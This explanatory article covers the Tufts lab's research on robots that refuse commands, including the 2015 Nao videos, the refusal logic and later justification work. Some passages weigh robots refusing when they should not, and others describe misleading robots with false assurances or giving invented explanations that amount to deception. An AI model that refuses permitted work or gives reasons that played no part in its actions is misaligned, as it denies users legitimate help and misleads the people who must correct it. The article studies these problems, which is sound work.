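# Robots That Refuse Commands: The Work of the Tufts Human-Robot Interaction Lab

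## The lab, the problem and the video that made it known

The Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, in Massachusetts, develops robots that people can instruct in ordinary speech. Since the early 2010s, its researchers have also studied when a robot should refuse an instruction, what it should say when it does, and how people react. Most people who have heard of this work know it from a short video released with a conference paper in 2015. In the video, a knee-high humanoid robot refuses to walk off a table until the man giving the orders promises to catch it.

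### The lab, its robot and its funders

Matthias Scheutz directs the Tufts Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory. Its *Our Team* page lists his doctorates, one in philosophy from Vienna and one in cognitive science and computer science from Indiana University, and more than 400 peer-reviewed publications. Gordon Briggs, first author of the 2015 paper, was then a doctoral student under Scheutz. Refusal was one part of a wider project on robot conversation. Briggs's 2016 dissertation, *Toward Dialogue and Reasoning Mechanisms*, presents software that takes into account a speaker's intended and literal meaning, the robot's abilities, people's social roles, and norms of morality and politeness. Briggs then moved to the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory and kept publishing with Scheutz.

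Their robot is a Nao, a commercial humanoid made by Aldebaran Robotics. It stands 23 inches (58 cm) tall, weighs 9.5 pounds (4.3 kg) and carries cameras and sonar sensors, according to the two researchers' Scientific American article *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*. The lab runs its own control software on it, DIARC, short for Distributed Integrated Cognition, Affect and Reflection. DIARC is a set of separate components, such as those for dialogue, beliefs and goals, that exchange information while the robot runs. The lab's chapter *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture* contrasts this design with older cognitive architectures such as SOAR and ACT-R, and lists deep integration of natural language among its distinguishing features. That integration matters for refusals because the robot can explain why it stopped at a table edge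 only if the sonar reading of empty space reaches the part of the system that composes sentences.

Much of the money has come from the U.S. military. In May 2014, Tucker (2014) reported for Defense One that the Office of Naval Research would give $7.5 million over five years to a team from five universities (Tufts, Brown, Yale, Georgetown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute) for work on autonomous robots that can tell right from wrong. According to ASME's *The Moral Beauty of a Disobedient Robot*, an interview with Scheutz, who led the project, Rensselaer worked on the logic, Brown collected data on human norms and on what people expect of robots, and Tufts put the results on robots. Bertram Malle of Brown told Stacey (2014) that when robots interact with people and make more and more decisions, "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical."

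Briggs and Scheutz name no funder in their 2015 paper, so it does not link the Nao videos to that grant or any other. But Scheutz disclosed support from the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation in a 2016 essay for the public. A 2021 follow-up paper lists funding from the Army, the Air Force and the National Science Foundation, and a fellowship for Briggs.

### What it takes to accept a request

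A directive is an utterance meant to get the listener to do something, such as a command or a request. When someone asks a colleague, "Could you deliver the package?", the words form a question about ability, but the colleague hears a request. The colleague can understand the request without agreeing to it. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) is about this gap between understanding a directive and accepting it. The paper takes the distinction from research on conversation, where "weak uptake" means that the listener has understood what the speaker wants and "strong uptake" means that the listener has also accepted it.

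What has to hold before a listener can properly accept a directive? Linguists call such requirements felicity conditions, and Briggs and Scheutz list five for robots. Applied to the package, they come out like this:

1. Knowledge: the colleague knows how to make the delivery, including where the package goes.
2. Capacity: the colleague is physically able to carry it, both in general and today.
3. Goal priority and timing: the colleague can do it now, and is not in the middle of something more pressing.
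4. Social role and obligation: the colleague's job, or relation to the person asking, creates a duty to do it.
5. Normative permissibility: delivering the package breaks no norm, that is, no rule about what people should or should not do. A package of stolen goods would fail here.

Each failure leads to a different refusal, and the person asking can respond differently to each. They can fix the first by giving an address and the third by waiting a little. For the fourth, someone with more authority may have to ask. A person who hears only "I can't" doesn't know which of these to try, so the researchers treat the explanation as part of the refusal (they call it a "rejection").

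Robots could already decline directives in 2015, but Briggs and Scheutz wrote that most existing mechanisms dealt only with lack of knowledge or ability. Other researchers had built systems that explain why a task is impossible, and researchers in machine ethics, which tries to get machines to reason about right and wrong, were working separately on the fifth condition. No single architecture covered all the conditions and gave a fitting explanation for each kind of failure. Briggs and Scheutz expected this gap to matter more as robots improved, because each new skill adds to the things a robot can do but sometimes should not. In the podcast interview *Getting Robots to Say No* (Mirsky, 2016), Briggs called this the "reverse problem" of a field working to give robots new capabilities.

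The two neglected reasons for refusing a command, authority and ethics, are easiest to see in robots that don't consider them. Briggs, Williams and colleagues imagine two such robots in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (2021). One follows a stranger down the street because the stranger said "please follow me". The other pulls a board off the neighbour's fence when a contractor asks for one more floor plank. Both robots know how to do the job and are able to do it, but the first can't tell who is entitled to give it orders, and the second doesn't take account of who owns the board.

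In their 2015 paper, Briggs and Scheutz said that getting a robot to reason about all five conditions as well as a person does would remain an open problem for the foreseeable future. Even "I don't know how" gets complicated once a robot can learn, because it should then also work out who could teach it and how long the lesson would take.

### Three videos and their press

Briggs and Scheutz presented the paper at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Arlington, Virginia, on 12–14 November 2015, and posted three videos online with it. In the first, a Nao at the edge of a table refuses to walk forward until a person says he will catch it. In the second, a Nao refuses to walk into a wall of stacked objects until the person explains that the wall is not solid. In the third, a Nao in front of a similar obstacle refuses to switch off its obstacle detection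 because the person is not authorized to give that order.

The story began to spread widely about a week later, when Ackerman covered it for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*. Ackerman reproduced the five conditions, described the videos correctly and explained that a person who hears the reason for a refusal can supply whatever was missing. Other outlets soon followed, several of them drawing on one another's reports. UPI published *‘I’m Sorry, I Can’t Do That’* on 25 November. The same day, The Next Web's *These defiant robots are learning to reject human orders* (2015) took its list from Spectrum and credited Quartz for the story. Two days later, Neatorama's *Robots Learn to Disobey Humans* (2015) quoted the paper by way of the Daily Mail and, in mock alarm, called the work "an extraordinarily reckless act". The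 general tone was close to that of Slate's *Teaching a Robot to Say “No”*, which in December called the video "both adorable and a little ominous".

The coverage gets the basics right, but the errors begin with the second and third videos. Quartz's *Robots are learning to say no to human orders* merged them, telling readers that the robot would not walk through a wall because it did not trust the speaker. The robot's refusal to walk had nothing to do with distrust; the request that required authority was the one to turn off a safety feature. The Next Web presented the "not solid" video as a rerun with an authorized person, but the robot's response changed because of a fact about the wall.

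The lab had two Naos, Dempster and Shafer, and reports also disagree about which one was at the table edge. Vice's *Robots Are Learning How to Say ‘No’ to Humans* says it was Shafer, while Armbrecht's *What if robots learn to say no?*, written for the World Economic Forum, says it was Dempster. UPI doesn't name that robot, and neither do Briggs and Scheutz in the paper. All three outlets agree that Shafer meets the obstacle in one of the other two videos and Dempster refuses the unauthorized request in the other. Which robot was used makes no technical difference, since the reasoning is in the software.

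A more serious distortion concerned the kind of refusal the videos showed. Nobody in them gives an immoral order. One robot avoids a fall, another avoids a collision, and the third checks whether the speaker has the right to change a setting. Yet the International Business Times wrote of a "personal ethics system" and illustrated felicity conditions with an order to kill someone, and Business Insider's *Thank God someone is now teaching robots to disobey human orders* presented the project as a guard against people who would use robots for evil. The five conditions do leave a place for ethics, and the robot's one safety rule covers harm to anyone, including people, but the lab had not shown a robot refusing an order to hurt a person. Briggs and Scheutz themselves called the videos proof-of-concept demonstrations that still needed systematic testing.

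### The public case for robots that refuse

The researchers responded to the jokes in 2016, beginning with Scheutz's essay *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, which appeared in The Conversation and was reprinted by Time that April. The essay starts with harmless cases, such as a forgetful owner who tells a robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washer, and moves on to dangerous ones. In one, someone orders a robot car to back up while a dog is asleep in the driveway behind it. In another, someone orders a kitchen robot to lift a knife and walk forward when it is standing behind a human chef. Neither command sounds dangerous, and the person giving it may mean no harm. Scheutz concludes that a robot has to detect the harm in advance, look for a way to avoid it, and refuse the command if there is none.

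Scheutz acknowledges that the detection is hard. A ball thrown out of a window may land in the yard, or it may land in a busy street and make a driver swerve. A child may pretend to play catch and then duck so that the ball goes out of the window behind. To handle such a trick, a robot would need background knowledge about windows and streets and some understanding of what the child intends. Scheutz says the lab's programs are still far from handling any of the essay's examples, but he concludes that its work so far is enough to prove the main point, that robots "must be able to disobey in order to obey."

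The demonstration does not establish that last claim. It showed that a programmer can give a Nao robot a reason to decline a command and a way to state it. The argument that robots must have this ability is a good one, but it rests on the examples of the dog and the chef, not on the video. An owner who says "back up" does not want to kill a dog, so the car serves the owner better by staying put.

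Briggs and Scheutz made their case at greater length in a Scientific American article, which appeared online on 25 October 2016 and in the January 2017 issue as "The Case for Robot Disobedience". They open with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but say that superintelligent machines are, "for the time being", the least of their worries. They are more concerned about the people giving the orders, who make mistakes and sometimes lie. In their examples, a distracted cook tells a robot to pour the olive oil, not noticing that it is still beside the hot stove. A prankster in a park sends a care robot off to buy a pizza while the old woman in its charge is asleep on a bench. A man late for a meeting orders his voice-controlled car to speed up on an icy road. A disgruntled employee who knows the limits of a factory robot's sensors tricks it into wreaking havoc and makes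 it look like a malfunction.

These cases call for different remedies. The cook and the driver need information, which a robot can provide by objecting. Stopping the prankster requires a check on authority like the one in the third video. The employee is the hardest case because the attack relies on lying to the robot, and the table-edge robot has no defence against a false statement. Ronson noticed this in 2015, writing in *This Robot Has Learned How to Say 'No' to Human Demands* that the Nao accepts the promise to catch it and steps "blindly forward into the abyss". Briggs and Scheutz call their robot "credulous" and acknowledge that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. The best-known demonstration is therefore far more relevant to misunderstood commands than to devious masters, though the article names both as the threat.

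### Asimov's order of priorities, and refusing wrongly

Several reporters cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from the 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, by inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Under these laws, a robot ordered to walk off a table must obey, even if it would fall. The Tufts robot refuses, so Ackerman wrote that its second and third laws "get switched". That describes the refusal correctly, but the switch lasts only until the person says they will catch the robot, after which it obeys.

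In Scientific American, the two researchers cited Asimov's laws in support of their own view, writing that the laws, like common sense, suggest robots should be able to question orders that might damage them. The laws do allow a robot to question such orders but, as the 2021 paper acknowledges, not to refuse an order that endangers only the robot.

Briggs and colleagues find a better reply in "Runaround" itself. Two engineers on Mercury casually send a robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium they need to stay alive. The deposit lies among caustic vapours, and Speedy's makers have given it an unusually strong drive to protect itself, so it circles the spot, neither obeying nor giving up. In their version, Speedy reports the danger and declines, an engineer says they may die without the selenium, and Speedy goes. On this view, a "no" starts a negotiation about what the person really wants. A robot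 can also protect itself for people's sake rather than its own. If someone orders it off a cliff by mistake, its objection alerts them, and if they do it out of malice, its refusal protects the robot's owner.

The remaining worry is that a robot able to refuse will sometimes refuse when it should not. The Next Web pointed out that on a factory floor, any deviation from commands could injure someone or break equipment. Inverse's *Tufts Roboticist Calls for Machine Morals* moved Scheutz's example of a dog in the driveway to a country road, with the car traveling at 45 miles an hour and another vehicle close behind. Braking for the dog might then cause a crash, and it is unclear whether the car would also brake for a squirrel. The driveway is an easy case because refusing there delays the owner by only a minute.

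Scheutz says the lab's approach "does not scale": "We can only handle a small number of conflicting norms." In the ASME interview he describes a car waiting at a red light, with no cross traffic, while another car comes up behind too fast to stop. A human driver would run the light, but a machine that treated the traffic rule as a reason to stay put would be hit. To avoid the collision, the machine would have to rank one norm against another and account for uncertain sensor readings.

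## How the 2015 robot decides whether to obey

The robot in the 2015 videos puts each command through a fixed series of checks and refuses at the first one that fails. It does not have to rank one norm against another, as Scheutz's car at the red light would. Briggs and Scheutz published the series as a flowchart and the rules behind part of it as seven lines of logic, so a reader can follow most of the decision step by step and see where the published account ends.

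### From five conditions to four checks

The software runs four checks instead of testing the five felicity conditions (knowledge, capacity, goal priority and timing, social role and obligation, and normative permissibility) one by one. DIARC's dialogue component runs the process and queries the goal manager, which looks up and carries out actions, and the belief component, which stores facts and draws conclusions from them.

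1. Is this a directive for me to do something? The dialogue component looks at what the utterance implies. If it implies that the speaker wants the robot to do something, the other checks follow. If it doesn't, there is nothing to refuse.
2. Do I know how to do it? The dialogue component asks the goal manager for a script or plan that would bring about the result. If there is none, the robot says, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that."
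3. Does my reasoning lead me to adopt the goal? The dialogue component asks the belief component whether the robot's rules support taking the goal on. If they don't, the robot looks up the facts that stood in the way and gives a reason, such as "But, it is unsafe."
4. Did the goal fail? By this point the robot has started on the task. If the goal manager reports a failure and a reason for it, the robot states the reason. If there is no reason on record, it says only, "Sorry, I cannot do that."

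When a directive passes all four, the robot says "Okay."

The second check covers knowledge, and the third covers both social role and permissibility. Capacity has no separate check, so a physical problem would probably show up only at the fourth, when the action fails. Priority and timing hardly appear. Because the robot checks knowledge before social role, a stranger who asks for something it has never learned will hear that it doesn't know how, not that strangers have no right to give it orders.

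### The rule for taking on a goal

The third check is the one that made the robot interesting, because it is where duties and dangers enter. Its central rule is:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is what someone wants it to bring about. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "then". In words, if the robot is obligated to bring about φ and is not permitted to leave φ undone, it adopts φ as a goal.

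In textbook deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, having an obligation to do something is the same as lacking permission not to do it, so the second half of the rule would add nothing. Briggs and Scheutz give it a function by letting obligations and permissions come from different sources. In their examples, social roles create obligations and safety creates permissions. The robot can then be obligated to walk forward because of who asked, but permitted not to because of the drop. When the two conflict in this way, the rule favours the permission.

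An obligation exists if at least one of the robot's roles creates it. The paper gives two examples, in which β is the speaker:

want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ oblR1(α, β, φ)

want(β, φ) ∧ role(β, adminOf(α)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ oblR2(α, β, φ)

Under the first rule, the robot must do what a supervisor wants unless the goal is reserved for administrators. Under the second, it must carry out those reserved goals when an administrator wants them. Read strictly, these two rules oblige the robot to do ordinary tasks such as walking for an administrator only if the administrator is also its supervisor.

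Permission to refuse comes from two rules about safety:

unsafe(φ) ⇒ ∀α: per(α, ¬φ)

∃α: hasEffect(φ, possibly(harmed(α))) ⇒ unsafe(φ)

The first of these lets every agent leave an unsafe goal undone, and the second makes a goal unsafe if it could harm any agent. In Quartz's *To avoid disaster we must teach robots to disobey us*, Scheutz explained that if an action may cause harm, "then you are allowed to not perform it." This is formally a permission, but in practice it works as a ban, because the central rule never turns a command into a goal when the robot has permission to skip it.

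One more rule connects all this to the table:

ahead(noSupport) ∧ ¬∃exception(hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))) ⇒ hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))

If there is no support ahead, and the robot knows of no exception, then moving forward one metre could harm it.

Each of these rules is either met or not. "Possibly harmed" covers a scratch as well as total destruction, and the rules don't measure how badly the speaker needs the task done. In the retelling of "Runaround" by Briggs and colleagues, Speedy agrees to risk damage once it hears that the engineers may die. The 2015 rules, on their natural reading, would not produce that answer. The engineers' plea is a good reason to accept the harm, but it gives the robot no reason to think the harm won't happen. A person can change the robot's answer only by changing what it believes about the danger. Rank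 doesn't help, because the robot may still leave an unsafe goal undone however senior the speaker is.

### The conversation at the table edge

The conversation opens with two easy commands, "Sit down" and "Stand up". The robot knows both actions, the speaker has the authority to ask for them, and nothing suggests harm. Each time the robot says "Okay" and complies.

The speaker then says "Walk forward" for the first time. The language system interprets this as a wish for the robot to have moved a fixed distance of one metre. The robot knows how to walk and has no belief yet about any danger, so the third check passes and the goal goes to the goal manager. The walking script switches on the sonar to look for hazards, and the readings show no support in front of the robot. The goal manager marks the goal as failed and stores two beliefs, one that there is no support ahead and one that this is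 why the walk failed. The dialogue component finds the second belief and builds the reply from it: "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

When the robot first refuses, it is reporting a failed action. A sensor test inside the walking script keeps it on the table, and it has not yet reasoned about norms or applied its rules about harm.

When the person repeats the two-word command, the robot refuses through different reasoning. It now has a stored belief that there is no support ahead, so the harm rule applies. Moving a metre could harm the robot, so the goal is unsafe and the robot has permission to leave it undone. The central rule therefore no longer produces a goal, the robot submits nothing to the goal manager, and the walking script doesn't run. The dialogue component searches for an explanation and finds that it can prove the goal unsafe, so the robot says, "But, it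 is unsafe."

The robot has moved from reporting a sensor reading to drawing a conclusion from memory, though to a viewer it sounds like someone refusing to give in under pressure. Briggs and Scheutz don't describe how the robot would drop the belief if someone turned it round to face the middle of the table.

Next the person says, "I will catch you," and the robot says, "Okay." The person then has to give the command a third time, probably because a step in the flowchart deletes the speaker's wish from the robot's beliefs so that a refused command does not stay pending. After the third command, the robot says "Okay" and walks off the edge.

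Briggs and colleagues say only that, after the promise "I will catch you", the reasoning at the third check no longer indicates potential harm. The robot must now have an exception to the harm rule. But the step-by-step account in the 2015 paper stops at the second refusal, and none of the seven rules leads from the promise to an exception. Something else in the software must connect a catch with a safe landing, perhaps a rule written for the demonstration.

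The fourth check is also puzzling. The drop is still there on the third attempt, so the sonar test in the walking script should make the goal fail again, as it did on the first. It evidently didn't, and neither paper explains why.

The published rules also contain no test of whether the speaker is telling the truth. *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, a follow-up paper by Briggs and Scheutz, shows how the software represents a statement. When a speaker tells the robot something, the robot infers that the speaker wants the robot to believe it. This leaves room for the robot to decide against believing the statement, but the paper does not describe that decision. In its demonstration, the person says, "The obstacle is not solid," and the robot says "Okay" and walks at the next command. The paper refers readers to the 2015 paper for details of how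 new facts can remove an objection, but the 2015 paper contains little on this beyond the exception clause.

Briggs had already argued in 2012, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, that people can deceive morally sensitive machines even in simple settings, and that such machines will need "sophisticated cognitive faculties" to avoid unethical behaviour. The table-edge robot shows no sign of these faculties, but a later Tufts robot, described in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022), rejects a safety assurance from a speaker it does not trust.

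### The wall and the switch

The obstacle demonstration works in much the same way, with a possible collision in place of a fall. The 2015 paper does not print the rule for collisions, but the follow-up paper describes a similar exchange, including the timing of the robot's replies. When told to "go straight please", the robot first gives a provisional "Okay", because the goal is in progress and nothing has gone wrong yet. When the obstacle then makes the goal fail, the robot apologizes and says that it can't.

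The robot refuses to switch off obstacle detection because of the speaker's role, not because of safety. In Armbrecht's account of that video, the robot replies, "You are not authorized to do that." Briggs and Scheutz say that this demonstration uses the supervisor and administrator rules. Switching off the detection is evidently a goal reserved for administrators, so the supervisor rule doesn't apply. The administrator rule doesn't apply either, because the speaker is not an administrator. The robot therefore has no obligation to obey, so the first half of the central rule is not met, and no fact about the wall would change that.

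It makes sense to reserve this goal because the robot's beliefs about hazards come from its sensors, and a robot that cannot detect a wall has no reason to refuse to walk into it. But as Vice noticed, in the other obstacle video Briggs gets the robot to comply by telling it something about the obstacle, without asking it to turn anything off. Under the published rules, the robot checks a speaker's role before accepting an order but not before accepting a factual claim. Someone without the authority to disable the detector could therefore get the robot to walk into a brick wall by saying that the wall is soft.

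### How far the evidence goes

The only concrete harm rule in the paper concerns the robot itself moving one metre towards a drop. To handle the dog in the driveway, a programmer would have to add a rule about cars and animals and a way of recognizing a dog, then do something similar for every other kind of accident. Most of the difficulty lies in supplying these rules and ways of recognizing things, since the logic would pass the conclusion along correctly once it had them.

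Ackerman pointed out in 2015 that under the fifth condition, "a thing is okay to do if the robot doesn't know that it's dangerous." The first "Walk forward" command, for example, passed the third check even though the robot was already standing at the edge. Only the sonar test prevented a fall, and the two researchers acknowledged in Scientific American that the robot could detect no danger other than a hazard ahead of it. But a robot that needed proof of safety before every action would hardly ever move, because it could almost never rule out all harm to everyone.

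The robot's explanations are also less general than they sound. Briggs and Scheutz describe the function that explains a failure at the third check as "currently hand-crafted" and say they want a more general one. The function that explains failed actions works case by case too. The explanations are accurate because the robot itself finds the fact that blocked the command, but a new kind of reason would need a new case.

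The paper reports no trials, success rates or participants. It describes two kinds of planned test. In the first, researchers would run many commands through the language system in simulation, varying circumstances such as whether the robot was busy or had broken arms, and ask people online how appropriate, helpful and informative the replies were. In the second, people would give a Nao spoken orders in person and rate it afterwards. The videos are good evidence that the components can work together on a real robot, but they can't show how often the robot would refuse the right commands or how it would cope with a speaker who had not rehearsed the conversation.

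### Who may overrule a refusal

At the table edge, the person overcomes the refusal by removing the reason for it. The 2015 rules have no provision for someone who accepts that the reason is sound but still wants the robot to go ahead. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that people should sometimes make the final decision, and they sort refusals by whether a user may override them.

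| Reason for the refusal | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal in this scheme, the user must show that they have the authority and agree to take on the liability. If the refusal is ethical or legal, the user must also argue the point with the machine. The table-edge refusal would fall under danger to the machine, where Slavkovik and colleagues ask whose machine would be damaged. The Tufts rules don't mention ownership.

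The best-argued row in the table concerns the robot's surroundings. A surgeon may accept a risk on their own behalf, but the operator of an industrial robot has no right to accept one for nearby workers who have not agreed to it. The same argument counts against the row on unethical and illegal tasks. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails. The table would let the user insist and take the liability, although the recipients have not consented either. Slavkovik and colleagues reply, in effect, that machines are tools that extend a person's will and that a person who knowingly breaks a norm should answer for it, but holding the user responsible afterwards does little to help the victims.

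The paper is also inconsistent about danger to the user. Its first example is a robot guide dog that refuses to cross on a green light because a driver is running the red. Discussing that case, Slavkovik and colleagues say the human should have no choice when obeying would directly cause serious harm to the user or someone else, but their table lets the user override the refusal. One could reconcile the two by distinguishing risks the user understands from risks they can't see, but the paper doesn't make that distinction. It is a position paper, and Slavkovik and colleagues call the scheme a sketch.

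Slavkovik and colleagues also criticize the 2015 process, writing that Briggs and Scheutz don't consider that a robot may have its own schedule, which a request could disrupt. This is wrong about the conditions, because the third is "goal priority and timing", which Slavkovik and colleagues list themselves two sections earlier. Briggs's dissertation also names priority and timing among the things a robot must reason about, and the follow-up paper imagines a robot that answers a request for water with "Yes. But now I am busy with a higher priority task."

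The criticism is mostly accurate about the mechanism. The dialogue component's query about whether the robot should adopt a goal includes a slot for priority, written P in goal(self, φ, P). None of the seven rules fills that slot or compares one goal with another, and the central rule omits the slot altogether. No video shows a busy robot, and the 2015 paper mentions one only in its plans for future tests. Slavkovik and colleagues also raise a case that the third condition does not obviously cover, in which a cleaning robot is free and able to mop up a spill but declines because another robot will clean that floor later.

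## How later robots justify a refusal

When the 2015 robot said "But, it is unsafe", it didn't tell the person what could go wrong or which rule applied. In their 2022 paper, Scheutz and colleagues describe robots that can add a justification, an explanation that cites the norm and the facts behind it. Four short videos show the software running on two autonomous robots, the small Nao and the larger PR2, which has arms, grippers and a wheeled base.

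### Four checks in a new order

The software considers four aspects of an instruction, in this order:

1. Authorization: may this speaker give the robot orders, in general and in this situation? A traffic guard may tell a robot to wait at a crossing.
2. Capability: does the robot know how to do the task, can it do it here, and is it likely enough to succeed? A robot waiter that usually drops cups should not agree to serve coffee.
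3. Obligation and permission: does the robot owe this to this person now, or does a more urgent duty come first?
4. Normative conformity: would doing the task break a norm, and would leaving it undone break one?

The later checks keep all five conditions from 2015 but group them differently. The first check is whether the speaker has the right to give the robot orders, which was part of the old condition on social role. The second combines knowledge and capacity. The third combines priority and timing with the other part of the social role condition, the robot's duty to obey. Permissibility is still last. The robot now checks authority before knowledge, so if a stranger ordered it to do a task it didn't know, it would refuse on the grounds that the speaker is a stranger.

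The demonstrations fit this scheme loosely. The robot never refuses a command in them because the speaker has no right to give it orders. In the paper's example of an authorization failure, which involves a mug, a norm about property blocks the request.

### Ravenna's mug

A person says, "Give me the mug, Andy." The language system turns this into a wish:

want(human, did(self, give(self, human, mug)))

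The robot's database holds one relevant fact, that the mug belongs to Ravenna, and one relevant rule, given here in slightly simplified notation:

belongsTo(X, Y) ∧ ¬gavePermission(Y, A, X) ⇒ ¬isProper(did(A, use(X)))

In words, if X belongs to Y, and Y has never permitted A to use X, then it is not proper for A to use X. Here X is the mug, Y is Ravenna and A is the robot. The robot has no record of Ravenna's permission, so both premises hold and it derives:

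¬isProper(did(self, use(mug)))

The "give" action has a precondition, which is that it must be proper for the giver to use the object. That precondition now fails, so the robot concludes that it may not hand over the mug:

¬permitted(did(self, give(human, mug)))

The language generator turns this conclusion into "I should not give you the mug". To explain why, the software finds the rule that produced the conclusion and takes its two premises, that the mug is Ravenna's and that Ravenna has not given permission. The robot then adds, "because it belongs to Ravenna, and I need Ravenna's permission." If someone changed the owner in the database, the spoken reason would change too.

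This is a clear advance on 2015. The person learns what would change the robot's answer, and the same rule would stop a robot from pulling a board off the neighbour's fence, if it knew whose fence it was. But the rule is crude. As printed, it requires Ravenna to permit the robot itself to use the mug, so the robot would refuse even if Ravenna had already told the speaker to take it. "Use" also includes picking the mug up, so without that permission the robot could not even carry it back to Ravenna.

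### A squat, a step backward and a knife

The squat video begins with "Andy, can you do a squat?" This could be a question about ability or a polite order. The robot doesn't need to determine which, because it has no procedure for a squat and the answer to both is no. The person then teaches it one by telling it to raise its arms, crouch down, stand up and lower its arms, and the robot says "Okay" to every step.

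When the person asks again, the robot finds no stored fact that it can squat, so it inspects the new procedure. It goes through the steps, and any steps within those steps, until it reaches actions that it can't break down further. It then says that it cannot do a squat because it does not know how to crouch down.

That answer accurately describes the software, but it is misleading because the robot has no legs. Someone might try to teach it to crouch. If the database had recorded that this robot cannot crouch, the robot would have said "I cannot crouch down", and the person would have known to give up.

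In another video, a person tells a robot, "Walk backward." The robot may do this only if it has rear sensors or already believes that the area behind it is safe. It tells the person that it has no rear sensors. The person replies, "The area behind you is safe."

In 2015, "I will catch you" was enough to get a robot to walk off a table. As in the lab's earlier follow-up paper, the 2022 software represents the assurance as a wish that the robot believe it:

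want(human, did(self, believeFact(human, self, safe(area(behind(self))))))

The robot believes a speaker only if it trusts that speaker. It has no evidence that it should trust this one, so it rejects the claim, says "I do not trust you" and stays where it is. Scheutz and colleagues concede that this reply may offend.

The trust check deals with the weakness that Ronson noticed in 2015, but only for speakers the robot doesn't trust. In the demonstration, the robot either trusts a person or doesn't, and it does not weigh the claim itself, so it would accept a false assurance from a trusted speaker and reject a true one from a stranger. The disgruntled factory employee in the Scientific American article would probably count as trusted. The system will also reveal whom it trusts to an untrusted person who asks, which could help an impostor who can imitate a voice.

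In the fourth video, the robot holds a knife with a person standing in front of it. It raises its arms on command, but when the person says, "Now release the knife," it answers, "I should not release it, because releasing it is unsafe." Under one of its rules, letting go of a knife could harm a human if the robot's arms are raised and the human is in front of it. As in 2015, an action that might do harm counts as unsafe, and every action has the precondition that it must not be unsafe. Unlike the 2015 videos, this one shows a robot refusing an order because obeying could hurt a person, even though the speaker means no harm.

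"Unsafe" is a worse justification than the one about the mug because it doesn't tell the person standing in front of the robot that they are causing the danger and could step aside. Scheutz and colleagues shortened the answer on purpose, following the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The robot could supply the rest if someone asked, but here the listener needed it from the start.

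The robot also lifted the knife without objecting, because no rule connected that step with the danger that followed. The paper calls the general problem "AI-hard", meaning roughly as hard as building a full artificial intelligence. A robot would have to foresee long-term effects, risks to bystanders, and conflicts that arise only after it starts. It could simulate the task first and warn of likely failures, but people often want an order carried out at once. A robot short of time could refuse whenever it sees any chance of a violation, or it could admit that it has not considered everything.

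### Why the stated reason has to be the real one

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that when a robot works among people, its explanation of an action must report the process that actually led to it, including the goal the action served and the norms that constrained it. They consider it unacceptable for the robot to give a reason that played no part in what it did, however good that reason is.

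Their argument starts from a standard example in the philosophy of science. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun and the length of a flagpole's shadow can calculate the pole's height, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, a pattern that predicts a robot's behaviour may not show what causes it. The difference matters because people act on explanations. If a robot drops a cup, its gripper may have slipped, or it may have wrongly believed that someone told it to let go. Those faults need different repairs, and an invented reason leads people to attempt the wrong one. It can also manipulate them, as when a robot says it was "just trying to help" although nothing in its software represents helping.

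ShopWorld, a simulated shop, shows the kind of explanation they want. The shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch, and the robot can afford only one of them. It has two rules:

∀x. F(holding(x) ∧ leftStore)

∀x. G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)

F means "at some time" and G means "always". The first rule requires the robot to leave the shop with everything, and the second forbids it from leaving with anything it hasn't bought. The robot can't satisfy both, so each rule has a priority and a weight. The robot will break a lower-priority rule any number of times rather than break a higher-priority one once. For rules of equal priority, the weights determine how many violations of one are as bad as a single violation of another. The rule against shoplifting has the higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch behind.

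Suppose someone asks why the robot didn't leave with everything. The software finds the best plan in which it does, then compares the rule violations in that plan with those in the real one. The robot answers that it could have taken everything, but only by breaking more important rules. If the person asks which rules, the robot says it would have left with glasses it had not bought. The explanation uses the same rules and ranking as the planner that chose the action, so it can't easily differ from the real reason.

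Scheutz's car at the red light would need both this ranking and a way to handle uncertainty. ShopWorld has no way to handle uncertainty, because every action has a known result and the robot can see everything. Users must phrase their questions in set forms. They can delete a rule by saying "you may", and Arnold and colleagues describe no check on who is speaking.

Their case against purely learned systems follows from the same standard. A neural network trained on examples has no list of norms that its actions must satisfy. It can cite norms afterwards to explain an action, but nothing guarantees that the explanation reflects what caused the action. A better network would give more persuasive explanations without tying them more closely to the cause. Without such a tie, Arnold and colleagues write, explainability "is consistent with convincing deception." They do not object to AlphaZero,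 DeepMind's game-playing program, because an unexplained chess move harms nobody.

### Who writes the norms?

In 2019, a delivery robot in Pittsburgh waited for the crossing light on the ramp between pavement and road, leaving a student in a wheelchair stuck in the street. Arnold and colleagues use the incident to argue for explicit norms, such as one against blocking other people. But a robot with explicit norms would still have stopped there unless someone had thought to include that norm.

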